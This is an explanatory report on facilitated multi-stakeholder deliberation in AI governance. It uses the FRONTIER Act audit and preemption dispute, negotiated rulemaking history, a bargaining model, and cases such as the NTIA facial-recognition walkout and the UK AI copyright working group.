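# Facilitated multi-stakeholder deliberation on AI governance

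## What facilitated deliberation is and where the method comes from

In facilitated multi-stakeholder deliberation, the opposing parties in a public dispute themselves work out what the facts are and what to do about them, while a neutral person runs the meetings. This report calls the group that does this a facilitated commission. It is a temporary body whose members disagree with one another and are meant to produce shared findings and agreed actions. Mediators in the United States developed much of the method from the 1970s on, in disputes over dams, coal and pollution. People have since applied versions of it to AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence.

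### A dispute over audits and state laws

The method is meant for disputes like the one in the US Congress over the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and most of the dispute is over two of its provisions.

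Under one provision of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. For developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the bill adds assessments by "independent verification organizations" that the Commerce Department would license. The other provision preempts, or overrides, state laws on catastrophic risk. The sponsors want one national standard in place of a "patchwork of state regulations", as Jay Obernolte's office put it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

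An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had come out in June with a broader three-year override and drew wide criticism. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) collected the reactions. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that audits could expose trade secrets. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, liked the audits but wanted the states to keep leading. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the industry. Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted the government would have the staff to enforce any of it. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that state lawmakers also wrote to Congress opposing the draft.

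Lobbying changed the bill's text. After taking comments for seven weeks, the sponsors narrowed the override to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now backs the bill. This account comes from *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Lori Trahan's office. The office has an obvious interest in presenting the process as a success, but the group did change its position.

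Still, in lobbying, the sponsors write the text and decide whose objections to meet, and no group has to answer another. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that even after the redrafting, the override of state rules would take effect at once, while the market of private assessors would take years to set up. Timing is fairly easy to bargain over. Developers, assessors and state lawyers could, for instance, agree that state rules lapse only once a certain number of assessors hold licenses, but lobbying gives them no occasion to negotiate this.

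Courts answer narrower questions, such as whether a government order is lawful. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the department judged onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the administration's push had stalled in the courts by the time the June draft appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The parties to such a lawsuit would not learn what a competent audit of an AI model looks like.

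A vote may not settle an issue. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, but before the year ended President Trump was asking Congress to put a block into the annual defense bill, as Insurance Journal reported in *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Six months later the idea was back in the June draft. Often a bill never gets a floor vote. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

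A facilitated commission would put the people who now lobby, sue and testify in one room and make them answer each other. It would start with the facts they dispute: how many competent auditors exist, what an auditor needs to see, and how long licensing takes. Then it would try to write terms they could all accept. Congress would still have to pass the law, and the commission could influence Congress only because it would be awkward to reject a text that NetChoice and the attorneys general had both signed.

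### The terms, applied to the dispute

The *convener* calls the parties together and usually secures the money and the mandate. Here the Commerce Department could do it, or the chair of a House committee, or a foundation that both sides tolerate. The *facilitator* is a neutral who runs the process and has no vote on the substance. Obernolte and Trahan could convene talks on their bill, but they could hardly facilitate them, having written it. (US law uses "convener" more narrowly, for a person who helps an agency find out whether talks are worth starting and who would need to be there.)

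A *stakeholder* is a group that a decision affects, or that can block the decision or carry it out. OpenAI is a stakeholder because it would be audited. The state attorneys general are too, because they enforce the laws that the bill would override and can go to court. In NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 36 of them opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. The firms that would do the auditing are easy to forget, but they are also stakeholders because the scheme depends on them.

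A *position* is what a party demands, and an *interest* is the reason it demands it. Roger Fisher and William Ury made the distinction famous in their negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* (1981). In June, NetChoice took a position against the "aggressive auditing regime". Its stated interest was in keeping trade secrets and private records safe. The July bill keeps the audits that NetChoice opposed, but it addresses that interest by ordering the Commerce Department to write rules for handling assessment reports securely and protecting trade secrets. Similarly, Public Knowledge, on the other side of the debate, opposed the preemption clause because it would have barred states from passing even light rules on AI transparency, and a narrower clause addressed most of that concern. The unions' objection is harder to address because they say in their statement that the billionaires who run AI companies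 have shown they cannot be trusted, and redrafting a clause will not resolve that distrust.

*Consensus* means agreement that every member can live with, whether or not it is anyone's first choice. Some bodies require unanimity, and others allow a dissenter or two. OpenAI's Chris Lehane described roughly the right attitude when he promised to support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed" (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Politicians use the word more loosely. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, held back from the June draft because "you have to build a consensus", according to a report carried by the Miami Herald. He meant getting enough groups and members behind a bill. A majority like that can leave the unions out, whereas a commission that has seated them and works by unanimity needs their agreement.

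The *no-agreement alternative* is what a party expects to get if the talks fail. For a frontier developer, that means being regulated under state law. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted oversight of frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but only the Illinois law requires third-party audits (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). OpenAI finds state regulation tolerable. Lehane would prefer independent assessments under federal law, but until Congress acts he wants the states to converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt, an approach he calls "reverse federalism".

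If talks fail, the state keeps its own law, which a state attorney general may well prefer to anything offered in the talks. The attorney general then has little reason to bargain unless they fear that Congress will override the states anyway. Anyone convening a commission on the FRONTIER Act would have to deal with this first.

### Four forms that resemble it

Several other kinds of meeting go by the name of deliberation or dialogue, and they do different jobs.

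Deliberative Polling, as Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab calls the method, uses a random sample of citizens to show decision-makers what ordinary people think once they have had time to learn about a subject. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Participants received briefing materials that academics and civil society groups had checked for balance, put questions to experts, and talked in small groups on an online platform with AI assistance. The industry partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft.

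The participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to those uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also preferred agents that ask users about cultural norms over agents that guess. The Stanford lab planned a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

These findings are useful to a company, but the 503 participants were there as a sample of the public. They represented no organizations, had nothing to trade, and did not need to agree with each other. The companies did not commit to following the results. If Meta disliked the finding about user approval, nobody in the forum could bargain with Meta over it.

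An expert panel, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, brings together people chosen for their expertise to assess the evidence. The FRONTIER Act provides for such panels to advise the Commerce Department on granting and revoking assessors' licenses. A panel can judge how reliable a test for dangerous capabilities is, but it has no standing to decide how much of California's law should survive, because that is a choice among competing interests. A party that had no say in choosing the experts can also hire its own to dispute the panel's findings.

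Discussion meetings are the format most similar to facilitated deliberation, because the right people often attend. For the 2026 Ashby Workshops, the nonprofit Fathom brought together officials, engineers, executives, union advocates, religious groups and security specialists for three days of guided discussions and scenario exercises. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. One group role-played negotiations between the United States and China and found that it could not bargain abroad without first agreeing on a position at home. Another designed an independent body to rate AI products for children.

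Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) lists "common threads" and recommendations, including one to build independent verification organizations like those in the FRONTIER Act. It contains no text that the participants adopted and no commitment by anyone to build the ratings body. Former White House AI officials from the Biden and Trump administrations agreed about the stakes but remained divided on how much risk to accept. That disagreement makes for a good panel discussion at a workshop, but the facilitator of a commission would have had to keep working on it by asking what evidence would change either side's mind or what each could accept in the meantime.

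In an industry pledge, such as the recent White House pledge of September 2026, companies promise to do certain things themselves. They are able to keep their promises, an advantage that no citizens' forum or expert panel can offer. A pledge can also come quickly, since companies need not wait for government. Lehane wants the leading laboratories to start on voluntary standards "with or without government support". The weakness is that the companies' critics may not have agreed to the terms, so they remain free to attack the pledge immediately.

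### From river disputes to the Act of 1990

Environmental mediation in the United States is usually traced to a dispute over the Snoqualmie River in Washington State. Farmers and residents wanted a dam for flood control, environmental groups opposed it, and in 1974 two mediators, Gerald Cormick and Jane McCarthy, helped them reach an agreement. Later in the decade, the National Coal Policy Project used the same approach for national policy. John Dunlop, a former Secretary of Labor, chaired its opening meeting, and environmental groups and industry later agreed on several hundred proposals about coal. Most of the proposals never became law. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, a history of negotiated regulation, still treat the project as a model for what followed, because it showed that such opponents could agree.

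Peter Schuck, one of the two, had himself proposed in 1979 that federal agencies try "structured bargaining". The agency would set the limits, give every legitimate interest a chance to take part, and keep the final decision.

The lawyer Philip Harter turned the idea into a procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US agencies ordinarily publish a proposed rule, take written comments and issue a final rule. By the 1980s, courts and Congress had added oral hearings, sometimes with cross-examination, and demands for fuller justification. In *Negotiating Regulations*, Harter (1982) argued that these additions had made the system adversarial, and that the parties complained of delay and expense and doubted the legitimacy of the result. He proposed that representatives of the affected interests, including the agency, negotiate the text of a proposed rule before the agency published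 it. They could then address each other's main concerns directly, and a rule that the affected interests supported would have a political legitimacy that other rules lacked.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted a version of this the same year and labeled it experimental. By 1985 agencies had used it four times. The Federal Aviation Administration seems to have used it first, for a rule on flight crews' working hours and rest. The Conference then advised agencies to take part in the group themselves and to choose someone skilled in dispute resolution to help it. Even so, only five agencies had issued rules this way by 1990, which observers blamed on the lack of clear approval from Congress.

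Congress approved negotiated rulemaking in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. An agency head first uses criteria listed in the Act to decide whether negotiation suits the case. The committee normally has at most 25 members, and the agency's representative has the same rights and duties as the other members. The committee must try to reach consensus on a proposed rule. The agency commits to basing its proposal on that consensus as far as the law allows, but the proposal still goes out for public comment and the agency still writes the final rule. Supporters in Congress expected quicker rules and fewer lawsuits, and scholars have argued ever since about whether the procedure achieved either. Schuck and Kochevar note that agencies now rarely use it.

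It remains available, and the FRONTIER Act would create an opportunity to use it. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write licensing rules for assessors through ordinary notice and comment. The department could first negotiate a draft with developers, assessors and safety groups, though 180 days is not long for that.

Lawrence Susskind, a professor of urban planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to carry the approach beyond federal regulation, to public disputes of many kinds. In *Breaking the Impasse* (1987) he and Jeffrey Cruikshank divided the work into what happens before, during and after the negotiation. *The Consensus Building Handbook* (1999), which he edited with Sarah McKearnan and Jennifer Thomas-Larmer, is a long practical manual for people who run such processes. With the preparation and the fact-finding separated out, the work has five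 stages:

1. Deciding whether to convene. Someone neutral interviews the parties and judges whether they have reason to bargain.
2. Choosing members, so that every interest able to block or carry out an agreement has a credible representative.
3. Establishing facts. The parties choose the questions and the experts together.
4. Negotiating actions, usually by revising a common draft and trading across issues.
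5. Carrying the agreement out, with someone checking compliance and a way to reopen terms that stop working.

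## Deciding whether to convene and whom to seat

Mediators use a *conflict assessment* to find out whether the parties have reason to bargain. They conduct confidential interviews, then map the dispute and recommend in writing whether to proceed. Susskind and Thomas-Larmer wrote a chapter on the method for *The Consensus Building Handbook*, and the Negotiated Rulemaking Act contains a similar but shorter test.

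### Interviews, a map and a recommendation

The convener hires a neutral assessor and supplies a first list of people to interview. For the FRONTIER Act, the list might start with the frontier developers, NetChoice, several state attorneys general, the unions, the safety groups and some firms that hope to do the auditing. The assessor asks each of them who else to interview, and stops when they suggest no one new.

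The assessor asks every party roughly the same questions: what it wants and why, which of the other side's facts it doubts, what it will do if nobody convenes talks, and whether it would come if somebody did. The assessor promises not to attribute the answers, since people seldom tell an opponent what they would settle for. For example, an attorney general who would give up part of a state law in return for a say in licensing assessors could hardly mention it at a hearing.

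The assessor then draws up the map, usually a grid with the parties down the side and the issues across the top. Each cell records how much a party cares about an issue and why. NetChoice would care a lot about trade secrets, and the unions perhaps not at all. These differences are promising because they give the parties something to trade. The interviewees check a draft for mistakes before the convener publishes it.

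The assessor can recommend going ahead, waiting, taking on a narrower question or dropping the idea. A recommendation to go ahead comes with proposed members, an agenda, a timetable and a budget. The assessor often hopes to run the talks afterwards, and so has a financial reason to favor them. The convener can hire someone else as facilitator, but then loses the trust that the assessor built in the interviews.

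### The seven criteria in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act

The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) lists seven questions that the head of a US agency must consider before setting up a negotiating committee. The questions apply only to federal rules, but any convener could use them. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules for AI assessors are a fair test case for them.

1. Is a rule needed? If Congress passes the bill, yes, because the bill orders one.
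2. Will the rule significantly affect a limited number of identifiable interests? Probably. Few developers are above the size thresholds, and the would-be assessors, the safety groups and the states are easy to identify. A rule on every workplace use of AI would fail here, since it would affect almost every employer and employee.
3. Is there a reasonable likelihood of forming a balanced committee that represents those interests adequately and will negotiate in good faith? This is harder. No licensed assessors exist yet, so firms that hope to become assessors would have to speak for them, and the attorneys general may prefer to stay away.
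4. Is there a reasonable likelihood that the committee will reach consensus within a fixed time? That depends mostly on what each party expects to get without an agreement.
5. Can the agency negotiate without unreasonably delaying the rule? Public comment on the plan to negotiate would use up at least 30 of the bill's 180 days.
6. Does the agency have enough money and staff, and will it commit them to the committee? The members will need technical help as well as meeting rooms.
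7. Will the agency use the committee's consensus as the basis of its proposed rule, as far as the law allows? A company has little reason to reveal what it could accept if the agency may drop the result.

Parties have to trust the agency on the seventh point. In a 1996 case about student loan servicers, a federal appeals court held that nobody could enforce promises the agency had made during the negotiations, according to *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, a guide to the statute from the Administrative Conference of the United States.

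An agency head can go above the Act's usual limit of 25 members, but the Administrative Conference warned that negotiation does not work with too many interests, such as more than 25 negotiators. So most organizations have to share a representative. The agency publishes a list of the interests and the proposed members, and anyone who feels left out can apply for a seat. The agency's decision is close to final. A federal district court held in 2004 that the Act barred a lawsuit over a committee's makeup. The appeals court dismissed the case for a different reason, and one of its judges wrote that he would have allowed such a challenge.

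One critic cited by the Congressional Research Service objects that the criteria steer agencies toward rules on which consensus is likely, whether or not they are important. This would be a real drawback in AI policy, because arguably the biggest question in the field, whether companies should build much more capable models at all, would fail the second and fourth criteria.

### What each side expects if the talks fail

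The likelihood of consensus depends on what happens if the parties don't agree. In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer and a civil-society coalition must each accept or refuse a compromise on an AI law. If either refuses, the legislature passes a strict law with probability *p* and otherwise passes nothing.

The developer values no law at 100, the compromise at 70, and the strict law at 20. The coalition values the strict law at 100, the compromise at 60, and no law at 0.

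Without a deal, the developer can expect on average

100(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 100 − 80*p*.

It accepts the compromise if 70 is at least as much as this, so *p* must be at least 30/80, or 0.375. The coalition can expect 100*p* without a deal, so it accepts if *p* is at most 0.6. Both accept if they both estimate *p* to be between 0.375 and 0.6.

| Probability of the strict law | Developer expects without a deal | Developer accepts 70? | Coalition expects without a deal | Coalition accepts 60? |
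| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 84 | No | 20 | Yes |
| 0.375 | 70 | Yes, just | 37.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 60 | Yes | 50 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 52 | Yes | 60 | Yes, just |
| 0.8 | 36 | Yes | 80 | No |

Now suppose the developer and the coalition make different political forecasts. The developer believes *p* is 0.2, so it values refusing at 84. The coalition believes *p* is 0.8, so it values refusing at 80. Both reject the compromise. Each side is 80% confident of getting its way, and they cannot both be right. Better drafting will not help much, because a new text would have to be worth at least 84 to the developer and at least 80 to the coalition.

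The deal fails because both sides are optimistic. If they disagreed about *p* but were both pessimistic, with the developer fearing that it was 0.7 and the coalition fearing that it was 0.3, both would sign.

The calculation assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they judge a gamble by its average value. A risk-averse developer would settle at a lower *p*. The numbers can be compared only within each party, so the developer's 70 and the coalition's 60 do not show that the developer got the better bargain. Multiplying all the coalition's numbers by ten would leave its threshold at 0.6. The example also leaves out the time and money spent negotiating and the chance that the legislature passes a compromise law.

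An assessor may be the only person who hears both sides' estimates of *p*. If both sides expect to win, the assessor can recommend waiting for a committee vote or court ruling that might bring the estimates closer, or suggest that they commission a joint forecast. A compromise that trades several issues at once may also be worth more to both sides.

The convener may be able to arrange a *backstop*, meaning a rule, law or penalty that applies if the parties do not agree. A credible threat of the strict law gets a reluctant developer to negotiate. But if the threat pushes *p* above 0.6, the coalition does better by letting the talks fail and waiting for the law. The convener would do better with a backstop that both sides dislike.

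### Who gets a seat

When dozens of organizations must share perhaps 25 seats, those with similar interests usually have to form a *caucus*, a group that picks one or two people to represent it. The convener could pick the representatives more quickly, but may choose people who are easy to work with but lack the support of the organizations they represent. A representative the caucus chose can go back to it and explain why a painful concession was worth making. Everyone else at the table needs to know what that person can agree to on the spot and what the caucus has to approve first.

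Each member usually names an alternate. Alternates are useful if they attend throughout, read the drafts and speak only when the member is away. If a different substitute comes every month, the group ends up arguing again about things it has already settled.

Diffuse interests are harder to seat. Millions of people might lose a little privacy or pay because of a rule on AI, but few of them belong to an organization that works on the issue. An advocacy group can take a seat on their behalf, although most of them have never heard of it. The convener can also run a forum of randomly chosen citizens alongside the talks and have the participants in the talks respond to its findings in writing.

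People who are not yet born cannot choose or dismiss a representative. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner with a legal duty to look after their interests, and a commission could give one member a similar duty. In AI policy, other members might well dispute that member's view. Safety groups argue that future people need protection from a catastrophe, and developers argue that they need the medicines AI will help to discover. So the commission probably has to discuss the interests of future people, and not rely on one member to decide what those interests are.

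The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which launched on June 11, 2026, is a current example of choosing people for their expertise and standing. Two think tanks host it, the center-right American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the center-left Urban Institute. Its co-chairs are Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican and former Speaker of the House. City Colleges of Chicago's announcement, *AEI-Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026), lists 20 commissioners.

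Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers of America, is the only union leader on the commission. Joshua Bolten runs the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. Two commissioners work for the host institutes. Most of the others are economists or lead colleges, foundations and nonprofits concerned with jobs, and nobody is listed as affiliated with a frontier developer. The commission will hear from workers through listening sessions and panels over the next year, but it does not give them seats.

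This membership suits the commission's planned output, a series of "policy playbooks" and a final report in 2027, but it would be poor for bargaining. Cummings cannot commit other unions, and if the commissioners wanted developers to share data on layoffs, they would have to ask companies that have no seat on the commission. The announcement names co-directors and a research team but no neutral facilitator, which also suggests that the hosts expect the commissioners to advise rather than negotiate with each other.

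Politicians can also appoint the members. The *Economy of the Future Commission Act Section-by-Section*, from the Office of U.S. Senator Mark R. Warner, summarizes a bill for a congressional commission on AI and the economy. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader would appoint three members each, and the two minority leaders would appoint two each. This balances the parties in Congress, and commissioners with friends there may find it easier to get their recommendations passed, but it does not ensure that anyone on the commission represents call-center workers.

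### Money and the facilitator's independence

Negotiations take staff time and money that small groups may lack. In the US facial-recognition negotiations of 2014 and 2015, the privacy groups withdrew after 11 meetings and about 40 hours of talks, plus reading between meetings. A trade association can assign a lawyer to that work, but a consumer group may have only one person for the whole subject. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act lets an agency pay members' travel and daily expenses and, under certain conditions, reasonable compensation. A commission can also pay for technical advisers chosen by the poorer members, which may be worth more to them than travel money. Even then, equal seats do not guarantee equal influence, as studies of many cases show.

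A deliberation needs funding, and critics will look at who provided it. *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*, the Urban Institute's home page for its joint commission with AEI, invites "philanthropic, corporate, and individual investors" to support the work. The invitation does not exclude AI companies, whose products the commission is studying.

The commission's leaders already have ties to those companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Raimondo is chief executive of RAISE US, a separate nonprofit working to keep people employed as AI spreads, with Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its anchor partners. Its advisory board includes Ryan; Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist and one of the 20 commissioners; and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. With Shuler on the board, RAISE US is hardly an industry front,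 but critics of the commission's findings would still bring up these ties first. The commission could prepare by publishing every gift and its size, capping what any one company may give, and letting donors see drafts only when everyone else does.

Some bodies openly appoint industry figures as chairs. Chris Malachowsky, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, is one of four co-chairs of the AI workforce task force behind SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), alongside two senators and the president of SCSP, a think tank on technology and national competitiveness. A co-chair has views on the substance, which a facilitator is not supposed to have.

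To protect the facilitator's neutrality, the Negotiated Rulemaking Act requires the agency to check candidates for financial and other conflicts of interest. The committee must then approve the agency's choice by consensus, which gives every member a veto. ACUS adds that agencies may accept gifts to support a negotiation only if the gift creates no conflict of interest. A private convener can adopt the same rules, and can pay the facilitator from a pooled fund at a rate that does not depend on reaching an agreement. It also helps to require consent from a majority on each side before anyone can dismiss the facilitator, because otherwise the party that pays can threaten to stop paying.

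### The facial-recognition walkout of 2015

On December 3, 2013, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, announced talks on a voluntary code for companies that use facial recognition. Trade associations and privacy advocates began meeting in February 2014. On June 16, 2015, all nine privacy advocates who had taken part from the beginning walked out together. They came from groups including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Consumer Action and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

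The nine left over consent. They wrote in EFF's *Privacy Advocates Statement on NTIA Facial Recognition Process* (2015) that the industry side could not agree on a single concrete case in which a company should need a person's permission. After 16 months, there was no agreement even on what the nine had proposed as a bare minimum, that people should be able to walk down a street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name.

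The industry side thought the talks were going fairly well. In AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015), an industry group expected consensus on transparency, notice, data security and control over the sharing of facial data with outsiders. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group that now objects to AI audits, said negotiators were close to "putting pen to paper". NTIA also saw good progress and was disappointed that the privacy groups had left. These accounts are compatible with the privacy groups' account, because the two sides may well have been close on everything except the issue those groups cared about most.

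In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, Grant (2015) of the Consumer Federation of America, one of the nine, called the process "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to accept limits on their business. In terms of the invented example, *p* was close to zero. With no strict law in prospect, a developer that values no law at 100 will turn down a compromise worth 70, even after 40 hours of meetings. An assessor could have found this out in advance by asking the companies what they expected Congress to do.

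Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law, who also withdrew, blamed the trade associations that spoke for industry. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he said that Microsoft and Google had long ago adopted privacy choices that the associations were resisting, partly because of state laws. He had just lost a negotiation and was not a neutral witness, but his account is plausible because a trade association must keep all its members happy and may end up defending the least careful of them. A convener who heard this in the interviews could have asked the more careful companies to form their own caucus.

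The talks continued without the nine. On June 15, 2016, the remaining participants agreed to end the process, and a group of them reached consensus on a list of best practices, which was easy once the people who disagreed had left. Trade groups praised the three-page result, according to the National Law Review's *NTIA Multistakeholder Group Reaches Consensus on Best Practices* (2016). The text, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, calls detailed practices infeasible across so many uses and lets each company decide how to apply the guidelines. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) dismissed the recommendations as offering "no real protection for individuals".

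### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, founded the Partnership on AI as a standing nonprofit in 2016. By 2020 it had more than 100 member organizations, over half of them nonprofits or civic and human rights groups. Access Now, an international digital rights organization, resigned on October 13, 2020, after about a year as a member.

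In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership's publications would never match its position.

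Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, answered in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing industry practice takes time and that the organization had only two years of program work behind it. She pointed to a deepfake detection contest in which Facebook and Microsoft took part, and said work on fairness and transparency had influenced other companies, which she declined to name. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decides case by case whether taking a position would do any good.

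Even if Lyons was right about the influence, Access Now could not verify it because of the secrecy. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Nonprofits held more than half of the memberships, but the Partnership was not trying to settle any particular decision, so they had nothing to use their majority on.

A conflict assessor would probably have advised against seeking agreement on a ban. Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition, and no ban could satisfy both them and Access Now. Access Now's prospects outside the deliberation were also improving. It wrote in its letter that more governments were becoming open to bans and that it wanted to put its effort where it would have the most impact. Resigning is reasonable when a group can get more from a city council than from the deliberation, and a better facilitator might not have changed that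 decision.

### The British copyright code

The UK government tried to get AI companies and the creative industries to agree on how developers may use copyrighted works for training. It had first planned to let anyone copy works for commercial data mining, with no opt-out for the owners. Music and publishing companies objected, and the government dropped the plan in favor of a voluntary code. The Intellectual Property Office, the agency behind the abandoned plan, then picked and chaired the working group.

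The group began meeting on June 5, 2023. Its members included OpenAI, Stability AI, Microsoft and IBM, as well as Getty Images, the BBC, UK Music and the Copyright Licensing Agency. Getty was suing Stability AI at the time. The code was due "by the summer", according to Slaughter and May's *Code of practice on copyright and artificial intelligence*.

Wolters Kluwer's *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI*, a legal commentary, calls it sensible to bring such enemies together but criticizes nearly everything about how the office did it. The office never publicly invited applications for membership. One research funding body was supposed to represent academics, but it was unclear how it collected their views. The public could see the terms of reference and the list of members but not agendas or minutes. The terms of reference also did not ask participants to endorse the results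 on behalf of their organizations, so members could have agreed on the whole code without committing their organizations to it.

On February 6, 2024, the UK government announced that the working group would not be able to agree on an effective code. Copyright Agency's *UK working group unable to agree AI copyright code* (2024) reproduces the government's summary of the dispute. Rights holders objected to the large-scale use of their work in training and wanted assurance that they would keep control of it. Developers wanted easy access to a wide range of good data. The music publishers' association, MPA, said the group failed because industry executives disagreed about what a voluntary code should look like.

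The backstop was vague, because *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (UK government, 2023) gave only one consequence of failure, that "legislation could be considered", and did not specify what kind. Rights holders had just defeated one law and could hope for a better one. Developers could hope that ministers who wanted an AI industry would revive the exception, and in the meantime they could train their models in countries with looser rules. If both sides reasoned this way, they were like the two optimists in the example, though neither has published its estimate of *p*.

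### What has happened in Britain since

Ministers took over from the office and, in December 2024, opened a consultation. They preferred an exception that would let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. The consultation drew 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the exception. Creative businesses thought opting out would be impractical, while some developers and researchers found the proposal stricter than the rules in other countries.

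In July 2025 the UK government (2025) opened new talks with both sectors. Attendees included Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, the Publishers Association, the *Guardian* and Sony Music Entertainment. Gill Dennis of the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that the government had tried working groups before and should avoid another impasse. That December the government published terms of reference for a new technical group, this time under two departments as well as the Intellectual Property Office.

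The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 18, 2026) dropped the opt-out exception as the preferred policy. It found "no consensus" on how to reward creators fairly while giving developers access to good data. The government promised not to change copyright law until ministers were confident the change would work, and decided to leave the licensing market alone for now and collect more evidence. This was a partial victory for rights holders, who had fought the exception twice.

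They still have no right to find out which works a developer used. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose them. The government replied on August 27, 2026, that it was still considering the role of transparency, including such a duty. On October 13, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee for the subject, wrote to a minister to ask which department was now responsible for AI and copyright. Her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), also asked when the government would begin a promised consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, which had been due that summer.

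The UK government has since set up an expert group on labeling AI-generated content, described in its *AI Labelling Taskforce* (2026). Labeling is a more promising subject for agreement, because most respondents to the consultation had supported it in principle. Getty and Stability AI are still in court. The High Court rejected Getty's claim that Stability AI had infringed its copyright in the UK, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

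## How opposed parties establish shared facts

Opposed parties usually bring their own experts to a dispute. In the 1980s, families in Woburn, Massachusetts, sued two companies, W.R. Grace and Beatrice Foods, over chemicals in the city's wells and a suspected cluster of cancers, including leukemia in children. The judge divided the trial into stages, starting with whether the companies' chemicals had reached the wells. That stage took 78 days. The families hired 15 expert witnesses. The companies hired 28 and spent more than $10 million on this stage. The jury found against Grace only, the judge then granted Grace a new trial, and Grace settled for $8 million. The case against Grace never reached the second stage, on whether the chemicals had made anyone ill.

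Adler (2002), in *Science, Politics, and Problem Solving*, calls this approach "adversary science" and contrasts it with the methods of mediators like himself. In *joint fact-finding*, the opposed parties work together to choose the questions, experts and methods, and then to interpret the results. The process has six steps, though groups often have to repeat one.

### The six steps and what goes wrong

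The group starts by separating questions of fact from questions of value. "Is this reactor safe?" asks both how likely an accident is and how much risk people should accept, and an engineer can answer only the first part. *Managing Scientific and Technical Information in Environmental Cases* (Adler, Barrett and colleagues), a sourcebook for mediators, gives the example of a farm's proposal to pump more water from an aquifer. Geologists find that there is enough water, ecologists find that pumping would harm a nearby stream, and economists find that new farms would revive a poor area. All of them may be right, and another study would not settle whether to allow the pumping.

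Some parties argue about science because it sounds better than their real objection. In interviews with more than 100 people experienced in environmental conflicts, Adler and his fellow mediators heard of disputes in which the science was a "red herring". Before the group commissions a study, a facilitator can check for this by asking each party what it would do if the results went against it. If no party would change its demands, the group doesn't need to pay for the study. Groups that don't ask tend to discover the problem only after the study is done, when everyone accepts the results but keeps the same demands.

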